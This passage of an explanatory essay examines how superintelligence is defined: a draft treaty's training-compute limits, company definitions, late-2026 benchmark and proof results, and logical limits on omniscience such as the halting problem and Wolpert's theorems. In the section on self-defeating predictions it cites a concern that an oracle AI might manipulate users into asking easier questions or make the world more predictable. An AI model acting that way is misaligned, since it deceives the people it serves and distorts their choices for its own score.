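| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

For models that already exist, the treaty prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP. Governments would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly exceed that limit on a single unmonitored cluster.

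Under Article II, the parties to the treaty must assume that AI development aims at ASI if it breaks these limits without authorisation. They don't have to prove what the developer intended or what the machine could have done. The presumption doesn't apply to a hobbyist's small training run, which breaks no limit and needs no authorisation.

Arms control offers precedents for numerical limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent disputes over what vaguer wording means. But a bomb's yield is a fairly direct measure of its destructive power, while FLOP measure only how much computation went into an AI, and the relationship between computation and ability keeps changing.

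By one estimate, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A few months later it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate.

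The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets its technical body change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally bad, but see no alternative, because limiting only chips would allow AI to keep improving through better methods. They also concede that the agreement would not be robust if an approach other than deep learning succeeded with much less computation.

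The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same kind of proxy for a milder purpose. Developers would have to submit systems that cross a computing threshold to the government before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* says the government would test them for risks of weaponisation and loss of control. Computing power determines only which systems need testing, so a large but harmless system can pass. If its training used enough computation to trigger the tests, the specialist might fail them because of its abilities in biology and hacking.

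These tests would happen after training, when the developer already has the system. Someone could steal it, or the company could use it internally, before the government had seen it. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for stopping earlier. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Even so, MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the same institute, welcomes the bill as an "exciting step". The bill would also have the Department of Energy collect data to guide later rules, including possible rules for superintelligence, so Congress could choose a threshold once it knew more.

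*The FRONTIER Act* includes a test that weighs a leading AI model's expected benefits against the probability and size of the catastrophes it might cause. Officials can apply the test without deciding whether the model is superintelligent, but they need estimates of the benefits and risks, which would be little more than guesses for a machine unlike any before it.

### Do the limits catch harmless work?

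Limiting computing power would also restrict many large training runs that are harmless. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. One was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that used about four times that amount. It could not destroy humanity, but under the treaty, anyone who trained a similar model from scratch without authorisation would be presumed to be aiming at ASI.

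The proxy can also miss dangerous work. A model built for biology and hacking needs no training in law or poetry, so training it might take less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would still have to approve the run if it used more than 10²² FLOP, and could pause it if they noticed worrying abilities, but nobody would check smaller runs.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice some useful AI, and describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. They argue for caution because setting the limit too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low would only deprive people of some useful products. People could keep using existing models, and developers would not have to report a spam filter, because it needs far less than 10²² FLOP. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for larger projects, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests,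 including for supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The exemptions would protect some harmless work, but to grant one, officials have to judge that a system will be safe before anyone has trained it. The treaty uses a proxy because nobody can reliably predict this. The prediction may be easy enough for a self-driving car, but it is harder for medicine, because a model that can design new treatments may also be able to design new diseases. The specialist's developers might well apply for a medical exemption. Granting such exemptions freely would let some dangerous systems through, but granting them rarely would block useful medicine.

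The more likely the catastrophe is, the more useful work it is reasonable to give up to prevent it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and few people would disagree. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could accept the whole argument for using a proxy and still reject the treaty.

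### What companies say they are building

The leading AI companies describe their goals much more loosely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. In a May 2023 post, the company's leaders described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI, without specifying by how much or at which tasks. They thought it might be possible within ten years. By 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

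Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In January 2025 he wrote about AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", and in 2026 he described powerful AI as able to do most or all jobs. Glenn Lockwood, who collects these statements in his public notes on AI, treats the term as a synonym for superintelligence, which he defines as AI that outperforms humans in all areas. Amodei's descriptions are weaker, because "almost all humans" allows for some experts who are still better than the machine, and a machine could do most jobs by being about as good as an ordinary worker.

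Amodei's idea is closer to superintelligence if a model's copies are counted together. He expects that running a trained model will take millions of times less computing power than training it, so the data centre that trained it could run enough copies to form a "country of geniuses". They might qualify as what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence, even if no single copy outperformed the best human.

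In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would build "personal superintelligence", which would help each person pursue their own goals. This describes whom the machine serves but not how capable it has to be, since even a spam filter helps people pursue their goals in a small way. Microsoft's term "humanist superintelligence" also includes a purpose in the name.

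Lockwood says superintelligence, like the Turing test, is "easy to define, hard to concretely assess". That can suit a company, which can announce the goal to investors without committing to a result that outsiders could check. An AI that specializes in biology and hacking would not count as powerful AI under either of Amodei's wordings, because those two fields cover far less than "almost all things" or most jobs. A company could therefore truthfully deny building powerful AI while training such a system, which the draft treaty would prohibit.

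## Do present systems meet any of these definitions?

Every AI system, including a spam filter, meets the definition of "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434. The definitions that compare machines with people are much harder to meet, and by late 2026 prominent people disagreed about whether a machine had met them.

On 22 November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he named no model and gave no evidence, but that he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that an Anthropic researcher had just proved with the help of AI. Yann LeCun objected that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a weaker claim in September. Live Science's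 *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his suggestion that people might one day say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was launching.

LeCun's objection is stronger under some definitions than others. Metaculus's rules include physical skills, so a machine that can't drive doesn't meet them. Good's definition refers to "intellectual activities" and Bostrom's to "cognitive performance", which arguably exclude driving. Refuting Musk under those two definitions requires examples of mental tasks that people still do better than machines.

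### Exams and open problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Musk's claim. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose setters already know the answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when the research group Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.)

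High marks on such an exam show that a machine can find answers that some mathematicians already have. Open problems are a harder test, because nobody has solved them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose problems he considered difficult and important. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

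GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

The 3% score is better evidence of superhuman ability than the 97.6% score, because nobody had solved any of these problems when the test began. It isn't proof, because any good mathematician might have solved some of them in a few months, and nobody gave a group of mathematicians the same 68 problems with a deadline. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

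Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of its 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Outside a fixed test like Epoch's, it is hard to know how often a model fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from twenty attempts or a thousand, and so can't judge how reliable the model is.

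### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, and that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof a day later. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize.

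Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He says he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

It is unclear how much Claude needed Alpöge's help. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier attempt in which a staff member simply told Claude to try the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference three months later, or he may have had a better model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did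 not say which version he used. Definitions of superintelligence concern what a machine can do by itself, so a proof produced with a gifted mathematician does not yet show that Claude meets one.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, tested about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

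The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that also keep Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

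The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because they all play under the same conditions. A harness that keeps a model's reasoning between moves seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

In the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the median is a low standard for superintelligence, especially because ARC Prize did not select the players for skill at puzzles. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a system reaches Level 2 by beating the median skilled adult, and Level 5 only by beating the best. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended.

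### Arguing with experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. In four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive than the experts. They were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

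The AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could tie with it. This is evidence for what Bostrom called speed superintelligence, in one skill, but gives little support to the idea that the AI understands people better than the experts do. The win still counts under most definitions, which depend only on results. However, the conversations were all in text, so canvassers could not use facial expressions or tone of voice.

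### A week of work, if a computer can mark it

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. For example, a model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and few ten-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours.

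This method works only if some tasks are too hard for the model. When a model completes nearly everything in the suite, its success rate never drops to half, and testers have to guess the task length at which it would. The best models reached that point in the spring of 2026, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

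The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. This works well for coding and mathematics, but no computer can check whether a research direction was a good choice.

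Figures from inside OpenAI are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, compared with about forty hours in METR's suite. Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tidy tasks with clear results. OpenAI's figures support him about the present level, but they are rising quickly. In March, the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23%.

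*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested research judgment directly. Its researchers took two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so no model could have read the answers. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July, but METR's more recent results show the same weakness.

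### What a jagged profile does to "virtually all"

AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's, so an examiner can't test a few and infer the rest, as they can with a person. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can usually also plan a week's meals, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics when it scored under 10% on the ARC games that ordinary people solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the harness was partly responsible for the low score. Astra, which solved those Erdős problems, scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as shopping and budgeting, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

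Evaluators have to check tasks one by one to show that a jagged system beats humans at virtually all of them. The result also depends on the system's weakest abilities, since a new success in mathematics doesn't make up for the tasks where it still does worse than humans.

Weak spots matter even more when tasks are steps in a larger job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the others, the agents would complete the project without help only 7% of the time (0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25).

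In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scoring system that shows how uneven an AI's abilities are. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning and memory, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10%, and a system is an AGI if it scores 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for two abilities and zero for storing new long-term memories. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

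The 10% cap on each ability stops a system from making up for a bad memory with brilliant mathematics. But a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than one that matched an educated adult, so the score can't show whether a system is superintelligent.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining weaknesses are superficial. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he argues that models already have the intelligence to greatly surpass humans in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He may be right about some weaknesses. For example, a model that can't launch a training run may just be unfamiliar with the company's software. But models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires no plumbing or experiments. If Wang is right about the cause,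 there is reason to expect models to outperform people at virtually all tasks soon, but they don't yet, since they still do worse at many.

### Beating a person and beating a research field

Nearly all of this evidence compares AI with individuals. The debaters argued one at a time, the ARC players played alone, and METR measures tasks by how long they take one expert. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence involves twenty thousand experts working for ten years, which is about ten million working weeks. The best models succeed only half the time on tasks that take one expert about a week.

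That ratio doesn't settle the matter, because developers can also run AI systems in large numbers. In September, OpenAI claimed that its AI had helped to solve part of another Clay Institute prize problem. Business Today reports that the effort used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, enough to pay a hundred mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. Nobody has compared the AI systems with a group of a hundred mathematicians, or with one of twenty thousand.

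Old open problems are an indirect substitute, since a whole field of researchers has already failed to solve them. But those researchers may not have tried as hard as a problem's age suggests. Many experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear way to attack it, according to International Business Times. A machine that solves such a problem has beaten a century and a half of occasional attempts. That is impressive, but easier than beating a large organised team that works on nothing else. Humans also chose these problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an enthusiastic survey of November's results, concedes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

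A METR study of Anthropic comes closest to measuring what AI can do for a large expert organisation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, AI makes a team of experts much more productive, but there is little evidence either way on whether AI could outperform the same team working without AI.

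### The verdicts

| Definition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | It covers all AI | None | Met |
| Sanders and Casar's breadth test | AI matches people at mathematics, coding, persuasion and new games | It is weak at research judgment | Arguably met |
| *A Definition of AGI* | GPT-5 scored 57% | It had no long-term memory storage | Not met in 2025 |
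| Good, 1965 | Solutions to open problems | People score philosophical arguments better | Not met |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014 | Wins over experts in several fields | Judgment matters in most fields | Probably not met |
| Level 5 of *Levels of AGI* | Wins over experts in several fields | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks | Not shown |
| Metaculus's rules | AI equals the best humans at some tasks | Driving, robotics | Not met |
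| DeepMind's ASI | Solutions to problems that a field had left open | AI still loses to individuals at some tasks | Not met |

The second row could matter in practice because Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any system that passes the test. If matching ordinary adults is enough to pass, a prosecutor could make a good case that GPT-6 Astra already passes.

A machine that loses to individuals at many kinds of task doesn't meet DeepMind's definition, which requires it to outperform a team of thousands of experts in virtually all domains. No one needs to assemble the team to check this, because a well-chosen team does at least as well as its best member.

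Musk's view is easiest to defend under Bostrom's definitions, because he could treat judgment as one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. But judgment is much broader than a single task like tic-tac-toe, since science, law, business and politics all involve choosing what to work on and recognising a good argument. Even the people most alarmed about superintelligence mostly describe it as a future development. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, expects the intelligence explosion in 2027.

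### Does the bar move each time a machine clears it?

People who think AI has arrived complain that sceptics keep changing the standard. Machines mastered chess, then university exams, then research mathematics, and each time the sceptics found something else machines couldn't do. ARC Prize is on its third series of puzzles and is already planning the next. It had also expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI, but Astra overtook the median player on this measure within months of the launch.

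Sceptics reply that the old tests were poor proxies. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without the broad intelligence people had assumed it would need. A test that works well for people can mislead when given to a machine, because software can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* adds that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, since a small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath therefore doesn't show how much closer AI has come to superintelligence.

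We can judge the complaint partly by what people said before a machine passed. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Bostrom asked for superiority in "practically every field" in 1998, when chess programs could already beat the world champion but no machine was close to meeting his definition. Neither raised the standard after a machine had met it. LeCun's driving example also fits the standard he and his co-authors proposed, which rates machines by how fast they learn, although by that standard he should give Astra some credit for learning the ARC games faster than most people.

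The complaint is fair against anyone who calls a test a poor proxy only after a machine has passed it, since no result could change that person's mind. Sceptics can avoid this by naming in advance the tasks that would convince them, and companies can help by reporting every failure. eWeek proposes a set of open problems that everyone agrees on beforehand, with all attempts counted. Epoch's Erdős benchmark already does much of this for mathematics. Research judgment would be harder to test this way, because experts would have to mark the answers and might disagree.

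## Could any machine answer every question?

Some people picture superintelligence as the ability to answer any question correctly, which is a machine's nearest equivalent to omniscience. This definition is attractive because it needs no comparison with humans and because one wrong answer is enough to disqualify a machine. *From AGI to ASI* rejects the idea, describing a superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" because of limits in logic, computing time, available evidence and physics.

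### Why a question might have no answer

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| The question has no determinate answer | How many grains of sand make a heap? |
| No evidence reaches the answer | Did Julius Caesar have an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon? |
| No single program can settle all questions of this kind | Will this program ever stop? |
| The answer takes too long to work out | What is the shortest round trip through these 25,000 towns? |

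A machine shouldn't fail for saying that there is no exact number of grains, because that is the right answer. But people disagree about which questions have no definite answer. The continuum hypothesis, for example, says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Some mathematicians conclude that it is neither true nor false, while others think we need better axioms. Only the first group would accept "neither true nor false" as a machine's answer.

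The question about Caesar has an answer, but nobody counted, and any trace is almost certainly gone. A machine that guessed would be right half the time, so the definition has to require reliable answers.

### The halting problem

Every program either eventually stops or runs forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first exception. It runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true, so a method for telling whether any given program stops would settle the conjecture.

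Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose someone has a program H that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
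3. Give D its own text, so that it asks H about itself.
4. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how H works or how long it takes, so it rules out infinitely many programs at once. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) cites it for this reason, in reply to the argument that nobody could show that a different task is impossible for every algorithm.

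The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a correct answer for any particular program. Each program either stops or doesn't, so there is a trivial program that prints the right answer for it, even if nobody knows which one that is. Once H has answered, D does the opposite, so a second program can give the correct answer about D. But the same construction produces another program that the second one fails on.

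A machine asked whether a program will ever stop can avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "I don't know". It can run the program for a while, answer "stops" if it stops, and recognise many kinds of endless loop. Better machines would answer "I don't know" for fewer programs, but no machine could give the right answer for every program.

The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. If 300 bits hold everything that affects a computer's next step, the computer has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have been in the same state twice and will repeat itself forever. Waiting that long would therefore show whether it ever stops, but at a billion billion steps per second the wait could exceed 10⁶⁴ years.

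### What Rice and Gödel add

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "hello". Blocking the output of any program P and adding a final instruction to print "hello" gives a new program that prints "hello" exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. A similar argument applies to any property of programs' results that some programs have and others lack, such as matching the results of a particular program.

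Therefore, no tool can correctly sort all programs by such a property. A tool can still prove that a particular program has the property, and it can always find out what a program does in its first million steps. Programmers can also write programs in a restricted style that makes them easy to check.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. In any such system, some statement of arithmetic is neither provable nor refutable.

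The halting problem implies that no system that proves only true statements can answer every question. If such a system could prove, for every program, whether that program stops, another program could search through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found the one that settled a given case. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Gödel's theorem identifies truths that are unprovable in a particular system, not in every system. Mathematicians can add such a truth to the system's axioms, which makes it provable, but the new system will have unprovable truths of its own.

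Nobody has a method that solves the halting problem for all programs, with or without a computer, although people sometimes take these theorems to show that human minds can do something machines can't. *From AGI to ASI* mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, Turing's proof might not apply to us, but a related argument would.

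### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose someone asks a machine whether a lamp will be on at noon. A device reads the answer and turns the lamp off if the answer is "yes" and on if it is "no". The machine can't answer correctly, even if it knows exactly how the device works.

The machine can still be right if it keeps its answer private. It could announce "yes" and write "off" on a slip of paper that the device can't read. The lamp would then be off, so the written answer would be correct. The machine can therefore know whether the lamp will be on, but it can't give a correct answer to a device that will act against that answer.

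Keeping the machine's answer private doesn't help if the device contains a copy of the machine, because the device can read the copy's answer. This is the case in Turing's proof, where the device D contains the machine H.

Some predictions remain correct even though people react to them. Suppose people avoid crowds, so when a machine forecasts x guests at a restaurant, 120 − x/2 come. A forecast of 100 brings only 70 guests, but a forecast of 80 brings 80. The lamp has no such middle value because it is either on or off.

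Sometimes either answer would turn out to be right because people act on it. If a trusted machine predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money there and it survives. *From AGI to ASI* raises a related concern that a question-answering oracle whose goal is to minimise its prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. An oracle that did either would score better under a definition that only counts correct answers.

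### Wolpert's theorems

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a general version of the argument, covering physical devices that predict, observe or remember. He described each device by two functions of the universe's whole history. X gives the device's setup, including the question, and Y gives its yes-or-no conclusion.

The device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every possible history where X = x, the conclusion is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

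Wolpert proved that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it can't infer. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's conclusion. To infer it, the device would have to correctly answer "Will your conclusion be 'no'?" If it concludes "yes", it is wrong because its conclusion isn't "no", and if it concludes "no", it is wrong because the correct answer was "yes". Privacy doesn't help, because the question is about the conclusion itself.

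Such a question can seem to be about something else. In Wolpert's example, a computer displays an answer today, in a universe where the present determines the future. Each possible state of the universe in which the display shows "yes" today leads to a particular state tomorrow. The computer must answer whether tomorrow's actual state will be outside this group of tomorrow's states. If different states today always lead to different states tomorrow, this is the same as asking whether the display shows "no" today.

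The computer would fail even if it had unlimited time, abilities beyond any ordinary computer's, or the correct answer written into its program. Wolpert concluded that Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

But Wolpert also proved that for any given quantity, some device can infer it. A second computer could correctly report what the first one will display. He added that these limits often don't matter, because we usually want a device to infer only particular things. For example, a weather computer can be useful for predicting rain even if it can't predict its own predictions.

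Wolpert also showed that no universe can contain more than one "strong" device, his counterpart to the universal computer that can run any other computer's programs. Roughly, one device strongly infers another if someone can use the first to put any question to the second and learn what the second will conclude.

This is because no two devices can strongly infer each other, a result that also appears in his later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Suppose A has to answer "Will B conclude 'no'?" while B has to answer "Will A conclude 'yes'?". A is right only if their conclusions differ, and B is right only if they agree, so A and B can't both be right.

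This still allows for more than one superintelligence. Two machines could both be far better than people at everything and still be unable to predict all of each other's answers.

### Is there a set of all truths?

The philosopher Patrick Grim argued that even a being with no physical limits could not be omniscient, because there is no set of all truths for it to know. He relied on Georg Cantor's theorem that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets.

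Suppose T is the set of all truths. For every subset of T, there is a truth about whether "1 + 1 = 2" belongs to it. Different subsets give different truths, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. But T has more subsets than members, so there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the assumption that T contains them all.

Alvin Plantinga, another philosopher, replied that omniscience doesn't require a set. A being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Mathematicians make claims about all sets in the same way, although there is no set of all sets. Grim answered that the problem arises whenever anyone talks about "every proposition", even without sets. Plantinga objected that this would undermine Grim's own conclusion, which is itself a claim about every proposition.

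The dispute matters less for machines, because people can only ask them questions written in finitely many symbols. One could list all finite texts, starting with the shortest, so the possible questions do form a set. Most of the subsets in Grim's argument are infinite collections that no finite text describes, so nobody can ask about them. A machine that answered every question people could write might still not know every truth, but the halting problem already rules out a machine that could answer all those questions.

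### When the answer takes too long

On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the effort to prove that no shorter trip existed. By June 2003, researchers had shown that every trip must measure at least 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units, or 0.008%. They finished the proof on 20 May 2004, after using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

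The most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, concerns the difference between finding an answer and checking one. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Is there a round trip shorter than 900,000 units?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the distances in a proposed trip. If P equals NP, every problem in NP can also be solved efficiently. The round-trip problem is one of the hardest in NP, so an efficient method for all its cases would give one for every other problem in NP.

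Most experts expect that P does not equal NP, but they may have been wrong about a related limit. The problem known as 3-SAT involves deciding whether a set of on-off switches can satisfy a long list of conditions. Around 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

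Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's algorithm still takes longer than any fixed power of the input's length, so it doesn't show that P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n switches, or about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 switches, ignoring constant factors. This is far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ possible settings, but still too many steps for any computer to finish.

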